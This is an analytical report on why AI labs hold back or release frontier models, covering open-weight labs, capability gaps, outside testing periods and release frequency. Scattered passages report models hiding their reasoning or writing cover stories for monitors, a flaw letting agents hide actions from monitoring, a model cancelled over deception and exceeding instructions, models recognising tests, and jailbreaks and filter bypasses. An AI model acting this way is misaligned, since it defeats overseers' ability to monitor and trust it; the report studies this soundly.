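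The interviewers asked whether labs would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who answered clearly, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, for example that it would vary by company. A higher share, 17 of 25, expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves, according to the paper's abstract. The counts may differ because a person can expect more internal use without expecting labs to withhold these models completely.

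| Expected outcome | Reason given | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Labs keep the models | Releasing them would help competitors | 12 |
| Labs keep the models | Chips are too scarce for both research and customers | 10 |
| Labs keep the models | Others could copy the abilities or use them irresponsibly | 6 |
| Labs release the models | Labs need revenue and investors' money | 10 |
| Labs release the models | Governments would step in | 7 |
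| Labs release the models | Some companies' business or culture favours openness | 6 |
| Labs release the models | Customers have expertise that labs lack | 4 |
| Labs release the models | Secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a lab that sold that computing for five times its cost would still earn only half of what it would gain by using it for its own research.

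The study is more useful for collecting reasons than for measuring opinion. Field and colleagues did not choose the people they invited at random, and only about one in seven took part. A single author grouped the answers into themes, and an AI model sorted them into the categories used for the charts. Still, the three main reasons for keeping models internal all concern other people: competitors, customers and those who might misuse or copy a model. The fear that a model might misbehave isn't among them, though OpenAI gave that reason a year later for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

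### Doubts among staff, and the pressure to release

By November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to more than two dozen sources who spoke to Mills. The sources said these models were far more powerful than any on sale and were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

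Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so their accounts don't show how common the view is. The claim about hidden reasoning is easier to believe, because OpenAI had already published milder findings of the same kind about GPT-6 Astra. Some of the people Mills describes want labs to keep their strongest models internal and release only products built on them for business, science or mathematics.

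A lab would find it hard to afford to hold a model back for long, because it has to pay for chips and training runs. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that "holding a model back is expensive" and that labs must raise another $20 billion every year by showing investors that revenue is growing. Anthropic has since gone public, and OpenAI was preparing to do so in August. Shareholders may tolerate a few weeks' delay, but they would probably object if the company's best product never went on sale. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

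Staff can also push a lab to delay. Several people who had led safety work at OpenAI left in 2026. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused in August. Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that other companies began to copy a practice once candidates cited it as their reason for turning them down.

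Anthropic raised a different objection to relying on internal use. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills. The summer's worst incident supports this, since it involved unreleased models. So does a review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, two groups that assess AI safety. Reuters reported that they found several weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes. Withholding a misaligned model from the public removes most of its users, but a failure inside the lab could still do some of the greatest damage, because staff may give the model access that few customers could offer, including to the code and computers used to train its successor.

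## Labs that publish their weights: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta

OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of 2026 deciding how long to hold back their strongest models from the public. On 16 July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a language model that it said trailed only the best models from those two companies. Eleven days later, it let anyone download the weights. Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion's weights about as quickly in 2022, but K3 competed directly with products that American labs were selling to businesses.

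### What a lab gains by giving a model away

Moonshot lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted K3. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model. American export controls have limited Chinese labs' access to advanced chips since 2022. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the magazine that publishing the weights lets a lab use computing capacity that other companies have paid for. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, seven providers were already selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models (Willison, 2026). Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

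Open weights also win users for a lab that has no sales network abroad. The American companies Cursor, DoorDash and Thinking Machines were already using Kimi models when K3 came out (Fortune, 2026). Some customers want a model that nobody else can switch off or filter. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff needed help analysing more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes the case and lists other business reasons for openness. A free model can push down the price of a competitor's product or become a standard that other companies build on. That helps a company that earns its money elsewhere,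 as Meta does from advertising and Alibaba does from online shopping and cloud computing.

A lab that publishes its weights can lose revenue, because any host can undercut it without having paid for the training. DeepSeek accepted this in January 2025 when it published its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone sell the model without paying DeepSeek. Moonshot's terms have become stricter. Its licence for Kimi K2, in July 2025, only required very large businesses to display the model's name. K3 is still free for most people who could run it, but a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot.

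The lab also can no longer recall the model after publishing the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) warns that during long tasks the model "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf". Two months later, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model went beyond its instructions. The two faults may not be equally serious, but if K3's turns out to be worse than Moonshot thought, the company can only publish a better model and hope people switch.

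A lab may not give that risk much weight. In Commey's model, a lab chooses the form of release that gives it the most profit after subtracting the share of the harm that it has to pay for:

lab's gain = profit − (share of harm the lab bears × total harm)

Suppose publishing a model's weights would add 10 to a lab's profit and cause harm worth 40, of which the lab would bear a tenth. The lab gains 10 − 4 = 6, so it publishes, and other people bear the other 36. They may gain more than that from a free model, but that doesn't affect the lab's decision. Conversely, a lab that earns a lot from a closed model has reason to keep it closed even when publishing it would do more good than harm.

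### The four dates of an open release

Commey suggests recording four dates for each model: when the lab announces it, when people can use it on the lab's own computers, when they can download it, and when a particular kind of user can run it. The first three fell on the same day for R1, but they often fall on different days for newer models.

| Model | Announced | Hosted by the lab | Weights | Who can run a copy |
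|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | Same day | Same day | Owners of large servers; owners of ordinary computers, in small distilled versions |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Same day | 27 July 2026 | Owners of at least eight high-memory accelerators |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | Same day | 4 November 2026 | Probably much the same |
| Qwen4-Max | 11 November 2026, as a limited preview | 16 November 2026 | None | Alibaba only |

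K3 had no release lag by the measure used for closed labs, because anyone could use it on Moonshot's website on the first day. But The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model* pointed out that until the weights came out, no outside researcher could confirm the model's size or reproduce its test results. Moonshot said it was using the time to settle technical details with hosting companies and volunteer developers. Selling the model without competition, another possible reason for a lab to delay the weights, seems a weak motive here, since Moonshot had more customers than it could serve by the third day.

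Most people can't run K3 themselves, even though they can download it. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, more than 200 times the memory that Stable Diffusion needed. To serve many users efficiently, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used in AI data centres, but K3 can run on fewer. AMD, which makes such chips, showed it running on eight of its own, each of which would have to hold about 195 gigabytes of the model. Even eight are out of reach for a small hospital or a hobbyist. For most people, publication meant they could choose which company to rent K3 from, which is useful when the original lab isn't accepting new subscribers.

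### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Labs that publish their weights also can't rely on a misuse filter, the safeguard Anthropic used for Claude Fable 5, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the filter out. K3 had little protection even as released. The Decoder reported that in a joint test by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, K3 helped write exploits and carry out attacks without refusing.

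Moonshot tried to build a safeguard into the weights of K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. K3, which Moonshot published in July, had scored 33%. The removal therefore reduced the improvement over K3 by about a sixth, and the new model was still far better at hacking.

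It was still an unusual step. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account of it frank but noted that nobody outside the company could check the figures until it released the weights. The removal should hinder people who use the model unmodified. It would hinder a skilled group less, because they could collect similar material and train the model on it, much as hobbyists trained Stable Diffusion to draw particular people.

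### Why Meta and Alibaba closed their best models

Meta did more than any other large company to make open weights popular, beginning with its Llama models in 2023. In July 2024 it released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI rated level with the best closed model of the time. Llama 4 followed in April 2025, also with open weights, but Epoch AI scored its Maverick version seven points below o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024. That gap is about the same as the one between o3 and GPT-5. Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, came out a year after Llama 4. Epoch AI scored it about five points above the best open-weight model at the time and lists it as available only through Meta.

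Alibaba has been less consistent about publishing its weights. It kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026, was the first Max model it opened, according to a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Three months later it kept Qwen4-Max closed and promised to publish smaller Qwen4 models instead. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the model with earlier Qwen flagships, which suggests that Alibaba abandoned a settled policy, but it had opened only one earlier Max model. OpenAI and Google also keep their flagship models closed and publish smaller ones. Alibaba's announcement did not mention publishing the Max weights, so any explanation for keeping them closed is an inference.

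One possibility is that these labs closed their models because the models had become good enough to sell. Meta's record only partly fits this explanation, because Llama 3.1 405B was as good as anything on sale and Meta gave it away. But that was in 2024, when a leading model could earn much less than it could by 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. They consider K3 and its Chinese rival GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

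Moonshot went on publishing strong models, so success can't be the whole explanation. Alibaba probably acted differently because it has a large cloud business and Moonshot doesn't. A lab that can serve its own customers loses sales when other companies host its model, whereas Moonshot was turning customers away. Alibaba's serving costs were also falling. Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion parameters per token, down from 95 billion in Qwen3.8-Max, and the cost per task on a company test of office work fell from $4.43 to $1.67. Alibaba therefore had less reason to let other companies bear the cost of serving its models.

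Government policy matches the release dates less well. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models, but Meta still kept its best one closed. China's president, Xi Jinping, called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in July 2026, a few weeks before Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Then, on 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or API. Exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licensing, and anything already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

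In theory, those rules make it easier to release a hosted model than a downloadable one, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a hosted model one month after the proposal. But Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro during that month, so the draft did not stop a Chinese lab from making a leading model downloadable. The draft may have strengthened Alibaba's existing commercial preference for hosted models. A final list could have more effect, depending on which models it restricts.

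### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it used the index to measure how far open-weight models had lagged behind closed models since January 2023. On average, open-weight models took about three months to match a score that a closed model had reached first (3.5 months in the detailed calculation, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3).

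Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January to May 2026 with a slightly different method. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, which is well inside the earlier interval, so the result doesn't establish that open models were falling behind.

The result depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so by raw score K2.6 was at least five months behind. But both scores are uncertain, and K2.6's range was 148 to 159. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results and treats an open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright,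 the average gap grew from four months to six.

A separate 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks used a simpler measure, the time between a closed model first reaching a given score, such as 60%, and an open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores in September 2024 that R1 matched 4.3 months later. The recent gap was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, close to Epoch AI's figures, and eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions.

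The most likely reason for the difference is that labs can train a model on public questions, or close imitations of them, which raises its score without improving its other work as much. Developers of open models seem to do this more. The Decoder (2026) reported results for K3 that fit this explanation. The model came close to the leading closed models on popular benchmarks but did much worse on independent tests of hacking and mathematics. However, the gap on private tests may be somewhat overstated, because testers often run open models through outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and a host that sets up a model badly can lower its score.

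Other estimates suggest that the gap is shrinking. Commey reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found the best open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months during 2025. Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras and found that open models caught up about twice as fast in each era as in the one before. But they timed how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of an era, and closed labs released newer models in the meantime. K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, but Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 four days earlier.

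| Estimate | What counts as catching up | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | No clear difference on a combined index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | No clear difference on a combined index | 4 months (6 by a stricter rule) |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Reaching the same score | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Similar results on cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 7 months |
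| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Matching a leading closed model from late 2025 | 4.8 to 6 months |

### Why the labs are further apart than their releases

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that closed labs do not always release their most capable models, and it can't score a model that has few public results. Its list includes an AI system for mathematicians that Google DeepMind described in May 2026, but marks it as unreleased and gives it no score. Tests can also understate what a released model can do. In one of Moonshot's coding tests, a weaker model handled 35% of the tasks given to Fable 5, presumably because Fable 5's misuse filters had triggered, and this may have lowered its score.

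The dates need correcting as well, because a closed lab may have used a model for months before releasing it:

gap between labs = gap between releases + closed lab's holding time − open lab's holding time

Moonshot announced K3 just 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, but 142 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, a model of the same class. Both figures understate Moonshot's lag, because by its own account K3 was still behind Fable 5. Moonshot's engineers also used an early version of K3 before its launch, for most of their work on low-level chip code. That period should be subtracted from the 142 days to compare when each lab first had such a model in use, but Moonshot hasn't said when it began. The gap would fall back to 37 days only if Moonshot had used K3 internally for 105 days, as long as Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before Fable 5 was released.

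## What the cases share and where they differ

The table measures most waits from a model's first public showing, because most labs, including Moonshot, don't publish the date they began using a model internally. The column of further reasons includes inferences, some of which the lab concerned would dispute.

| Model and lab | First shown or used | General availability | Lag | Stated reason | Likely further reasons | Substitute already public? |
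|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, Google | Shown 18 May 2021 | 10 May 2023, as Bard | 722 days | Safety and accuracy | Search advertising, reputation | Not until ChatGPT, on day 561 |
| Claude, Anthropic | Trained spring 2022 | March 2023, by application | 9 to 12 months | Avoiding a race | Few known | Not until ChatGPT |
| Imagen, Google | Shown 23 May 2022 | 1 February 2024, as Imagen 2 | 619 days | Misuse, biased training data | Reputation, little to gain | Yes, from day 91 |
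| ChatGPT, OpenAI | 30 November 2022 | Same day | None | Learning from users | A new business | Only weaker ones |
| Sora, OpenAI | Shown 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 298 days | Cost and safety | Other uses for the chips | Only weaker ones |
| Voice Engine, OpenAI | Shown 29 March 2024 | None | Over 32 months so far | Impersonation | Little revenue at stake | Yes |
| Grok's image editor, xAI | 2025 | 2025 | None known | Fewer restrictions than rivals | Attention for X | Yes, but much less used |
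| Mythos class, Anthropic | Used from 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | 105 days | Cyberattacks | Scarce chips, distillation | GPT-5.5, with safeguards, from April |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot | Shown 16 July 2026 | Same day; weights on 27 July | None; 11 days for weights | Settling details with hosts | Too few chips to serve everyone | Closed models only |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Delay announced 7 August 2026 | Businesses from 3 September 2026, others soon after | 27 days to first customers | Hacking ability, missing safeguards | The July incident | Fable 5, with filters |
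| GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI | Not known | None | Cancelled | Deception, exceeding instructions | A new flagship already on sale | GPT-6 Astra |

Labs explained most of the long waits by citing possible harms. None cited the risk of losing sales of an older product, although people familiar with Google said its executives worried about this. Labs sometimes kept waiting even after a substitute was available. Google kept Imagen closed for 528 days after anyone could download Stable Diffusion, and OpenAI still withholds Voice Engine although ElevenLabs has sold voice clones since 2023.

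### When a lab releases a model

A lab with a finished model can release it now or wait. It releases the model when:

revenue + users + feedback + not being overtaken > lower serving cost + better filters + less blame + protected old revenue + exclusive internal use

The left side is what the lab expects to gain by releasing now, and the right side is what it expects to gain by waiting. Blame covers only the harm the lab expects people to hold it responsible for. Part of the value of better filters is that they reduce blame, so this reduction should count only once.

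The balance between preventing harm and losing sales changes as the lab works. In an invented example, a lab expects its model to cause harm that will cost the lab 100 in fines and lost customers, and each month of work on filters halves that cost. The first month saves 50, the second 25 and the third 12.5. If each month of waiting costs 20 in lost sales, the lab works on its filters for two months and releases the model with an expected cost from harm of 25. If a rival launches a similar model early on and raises the cost of waiting to 30 a month, the lab stops after one month, and the expected cost from harm doubles to 50.

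Fear of blame seems to have mattered most for Imagen, Voice Engine and the Mythos models, though with Mythos, Anthropic was also building the filters that later let it release Fable 5. For LaMDA, the wish to protect existing revenue added to the fear of embarrassment, as the replacement effect would predict. Serving cost mattered most for the o3 preview and was one of two strong reasons for Sora's delay. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra to add safeguards, including some against the model's own behaviour. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of similar doubts, and because it had less to gain from another release with GPT-6 Astra already on sale.

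The labs also had reasons to release quickly. OpenAI wanted users and feedback from ChatGPT, and xAI wanted attention. Moonshot could win users for Kimi K3 while other companies paid for many of the chips. Fear of being overtaken best explains why Google hurried to launch Bard.

No lab in the table clearly delayed a product mainly to reserve the model for internal use. This is weak evidence that the motive is rare, because a lab that kept a model to speed up its own research would have little reason to announce it.

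Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude fits the inequality poorly. Anthropic had no older product to protect, and it would have received little blame if its chatbot had led other labs to hurry. The inequality can explain the delay only if its right side also includes harm that the lab cares about but others would bear.

Outsiders can't measure most of the amounts in the inequality, so they can make it fit almost any decision after the fact. It is more useful when one amount changes and the rest stay roughly the same.

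### Changes within a single lab

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, 561 days had passed since Google showed LaMDA on stage, and Google still hadn't opened its chatbot to the public. It opened Bard to everyone 161 days after ChatGPT's launch. Google had the same chief executive and the same search business throughout, so a permanently cautious culture can't explain the change.

After ChatGPT launched, Google took 428 days to release its image generator, Imagen, to the wider public, more than two and a half times as long as it took to release Bard. ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, while image generators threatened little that Google sold. If ChatGPT had made the whole company less cautious, the two products should have come out closer together. Google may also have had fewer people to spare for Imagen while it worked on Bard, but that would also reflect which product it considered more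 urgent.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would withhold Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged GPT-5.5 similar to Mythos, though slightly worse, at carrying out a cyberattack. GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI relied on safeguards that made the model refuse dangerous requests, and loosened them for vetted users.

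Two labs with similar models therefore made opposite decisions, so dangerous ability alone can't explain why Anthropic waited. OpenAI had more computing capacity and was readier to trust its safeguards, even though the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer reported that the institute could not properly test the final version. GPT-5.5 also weakens the case that attackers had no substitute for Mythos, at least from later in April. They would still have had to get past OpenAI's safeguards first.

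When Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, Sam Altman dismissed the approach as "fear-based marketing". Less than five months later, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor compared OpenAI's release to Anthropic's.

OpenAI's motives may not have changed, because Astra's hacking ability had triggered stricter rules and the July incident was recent. It also had strong reason not to wait long, since it believed Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models. Anthropic, by contrast, said in August that its own models required no pause, then paused general release of new frontier models in November.

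Company character may still matter, because labs can weigh the same harm differently. xAI's tiny safety team and Anthropic's costly wait in 2022 are hard to explain otherwise. But anyone who in April had labelled OpenAI the fast lab and Anthropic the careful one would have done badly at predicting their behaviour in August.

### What the cases cannot show

These cases are well known because a lab waited unusually long, released a model unusually quickly or caused a scandal, so they can't show how long a typical model waits or how often concern about misuse is the reason. If labs delayed ten models over cost for every one they delayed over misuse, but announced only the misuse delays, the table would look much the same.

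There are also about as many possible explanations as cases, and the cases affect one another. Google launched Bard because of ChatGPT, and Anthropic released Claude partly because ChatGPT had already made chatbots public. Models also changed greatly between 2021 and 2026, so comparing an early case with a late one mixes the effects of a lab's motives with the effects of what its models could do.

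Cautious labs probably also leave better records, because a lab has to explain why it is withholding a model but can release one quickly without explanation. In the transparency index by Wan and colleagues, xAI and Midjourney, two of the companies that released image tools fastest, both scored 14 out of 100, the lowest of the 13 companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were in a middle group that averaged 36.

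The hardest problem is that a safety reason and a commercial reason often favour the same decision. Suppose a lab values releasing a model at 50, but values the blame it would avoid by waiting at 60 and the serving costs it would save at another 60. Either reason alone would stop the release, so the lab can honestly say that it waited for safety, even though it would have waited anyway to save money.

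The details of a decision sometimes help show why a lab held a model back. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to security work, which suggests that a shortage of chips wasn't its only reason for limiting access. Google's decision to keep LaMDA closed doesn't show whether it was protecting users or itself, because an unreliable chatbot would have harmed both. OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra, which Gangwar reports was expected to be a major improvement at working without human help. This makes the safety explanation more convincing, though the loss was limited because another Astra followed in November.

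### How long outside testers get

A lab can support its safety claims by letting outsiders test a model before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists published testing periods, which miclchen collected with an AI model and spot-checked. The list includes only models with a disclosed testing period, so it may not represent normal practice.

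| Model | Outside tester | Testing period | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 6 days | 12 September 2024 |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | February 2025 |
| o3 | METR | Three weeks | April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks, with access four weeks before release | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 24 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 5 February 2026 |
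| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | April 2026 |

For o3, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks, which agree if OpenAI counted working days. For GPT-5, METR received its first version on 10 July and shared preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to act on them before release. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that METR's head, Beth Barnes, said OpenAI had given outside testers much more access than usual. METR's four weeks with GPT-5 were therefore generous by the standards of the time.

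The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 confirms the shortest period in the table with a statement from the UK institute that its testing "took place over 3 working days". The institute tested an early version of the model and later confirmed that its findings seemed to hold for the final one. It found no attempts to sabotage safety research, but warned that it had tried only a few scenarios and that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. Opus 4.6 could pick out the institute's simulation from a pair of conversations 80% of the time.

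The European Union's code of practice recommends much longer, giving at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods of testing. The code, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. METR's access to GPT-5 just met that standard, starting 20 working days before release, although METR's work took only about 15. The UK institute had three days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the recommended period.

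The code applies the same principle to outside testers, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it looks early for qualified testers and finds none. The first exception would rarely cover a new flagship, because the new model can score at most negligibly higher than the older one on tests of relevant abilities.

How much a test reveals depends on the testers' access as well as the time they have. METR received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards and could read the model's unedited reasoning, which lets testers find problems that ordinary users can't see (METR, 2026). A short test with that access could reveal more than a month of questions to the finished product. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published, which is a reason to read the report with some caution.

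### Whether testing delays a release

Labs mostly seem to have fitted outside testing into schedules they had already set. The clearest evidence is another test of Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, received one version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. The model's outputs so often mentioned being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without developing new experiments, which would have taken a long time. Apollo therefore gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

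Outside testing did not determine the release date, because Anthropic did not wait for a result. Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to fix the software used to test the model. It warned that a misaligned model could exploit such a role, though it saw no significant risk in this case. The time pressure suggests that the tests did not set the deadline.

Internal tests have caused longer delays at OpenAI. Axios reports that the company slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, and it later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company also restricted Astra's internal use before staff could widely use it as a coding agent.

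Authority probably explains the difference. Company leaders can require a model to pass an internal test, but an outside tester usually has no power to stop a launch. Outsiders did interrupt Fable 5 when Amazon's researchers got past its filters, but they found the problem after release, and the government enforced the shutdown.

Even a test that no model can fail may delay a launch if the lab schedules time for it, depending on what other work remains. If a lab needs six weeks to prepare its servers and outsiders test the model during three of them, the testing causes no delay. The lab could extend the tests to four weeks, the period the EU's code recommends, without moving the launch. But if the model is still changing until a few days before launch, outsiders can test the final version only if the lab postpones the launch. Testing Opus 4.6 for 20 working days instead of three would have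 delayed its launch by at most about three and a half weeks.

### How often labs release models

Labs have been releasing major models more often. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted the flagship models and major updates that five labs had released since the start of 2023.

| Lab | Releases from 2023 to June 2026 | Releases in the last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 |
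| OpenAI | 11 | 5 |
| Google | 8 | 4 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 |

By this count, Anthropic's yearly rate roughly tripled over the period and OpenAI's more than doubled. The totals depend on what counts as a major model. SwiftAlerts tried to exclude minor updates but included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it counted none for Meta, leaving out Muse Spark. The analysis was meant to test whether AI is helping labs develop new models faster. The rise is consistent with that, but also with more money, better management or a decision to launch improvements in smaller batches.

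A high release rate doesn't mean that each model reaches the public soon after the lab has it. A lab can develop several models at once, so the average number waiting for release is:

models waiting = releases per month × months each model waits

Anthropic makes six releases a year, or one every two months. If every model waited about three and a half months, as the Mythos class did, Anthropic would have one or two finished models waiting at any time. If each model waited a year, six would be waiting, but customers would still see a launch every two months. A lab that started holding its models for two months longer would have one unusually long gap between launches and then return to its old pace.

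Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and Opus 4.8 on 28 May while holding back Mythos Preview. It concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond its most capable model. By then, its staff had been using Mythos Preview for 93 days. Someone following only the company's launches would have seen two new flagships in six weeks and no sign of a delay.

Frequent releases can also consist largely of cheaper models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasised that both models gave better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. According to Rojas, GPT-6.2 Sol, the everyday model, costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, a quarter of the new Astra's price. Such a release can matter a great deal to customers but reveal little about the strongest model inside the lab.

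Releasing models often may make a lab more willing to withhold one. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in between. If a lab that launched one flagship a year cancelled the next one, its customers would have the same model for two years, so the decision to cancel would be much harder.

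## What release delays do to the pace of capability

The pace of AI can mean how fast labs gain new capabilities, how fast the public learns of them, or how fast the public can use them. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos 42 days before the public learned of it and 105 days before the public could use a similar model. Anthropic controlled all three dates for its own model, but not when another lab would offer the public something similar.

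### When one lab's restraint delays the public

The public gets a capability when the first lab releases it:

public date = the earliest, across all labs, of (date achieved + holding time)

The table below shows how this worked for the image generators of 2022. Labs rarely publish when they achieved a capability, so the table starts from the day each lab first showed its model and uses the release lag in place of the holding time.

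| Model | First shown | Release lag | General availability | How much sooner the public would have had such a model if this lab alone had not waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 6 April 2022 | 175 days | 28 September 2022 | 138 days |
| Imagen | 23 May 2022 | 619 days | 1 February 2024 | 91 days |
| Stable Diffusion | 10 August 2022 | 12 days | 22 August 2022 | 12 days |

The public could use a model of this kind from 22 August, the earliest of the three release dates, so only the first 91 days of Google's wait delayed the public. OpenAI's wait was much shorter but delayed the public more, because OpenAI had its model first. The two delays can't be added together, because if OpenAI had opened DALL-E 2 to everyone in April, Google's decision in May would not have delayed the public at all.

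The result depends on what counts as "such a model". If Midjourney's pictures were good enough, its opening in July cuts the first two figures by three to seven weeks and the third to zero. If only pictures as realistic as Imagen's count, Google's restraint mattered for longer, because the first version of Stable Diffusion probably produced less realistic ones.

The rule also treats the labs' dates as independent, but one lab's publication or release can bring forward another lab's date. Google's paper helped others build image generators, and ChatGPT made Google hurry to release Bard.

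With that reservation, when a lab holds back a model, the public waits until that lab releases it or another lab releases one as capable, whichever comes first. Other labs used to take longer to catch up. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but by July 2026 no later model had led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from November 2026 in which Amodei wrote that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab that held its best model for a year would therefore probably keep that level of ability from the public for only a few months, unless its competitors held theirs too.

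If every closed lab delayed its releases, the public would get new capabilities when the labs that publish their weights caught up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. The public would probably wait longer than that, because developers of open models cannot learn from closed models they cannot access.

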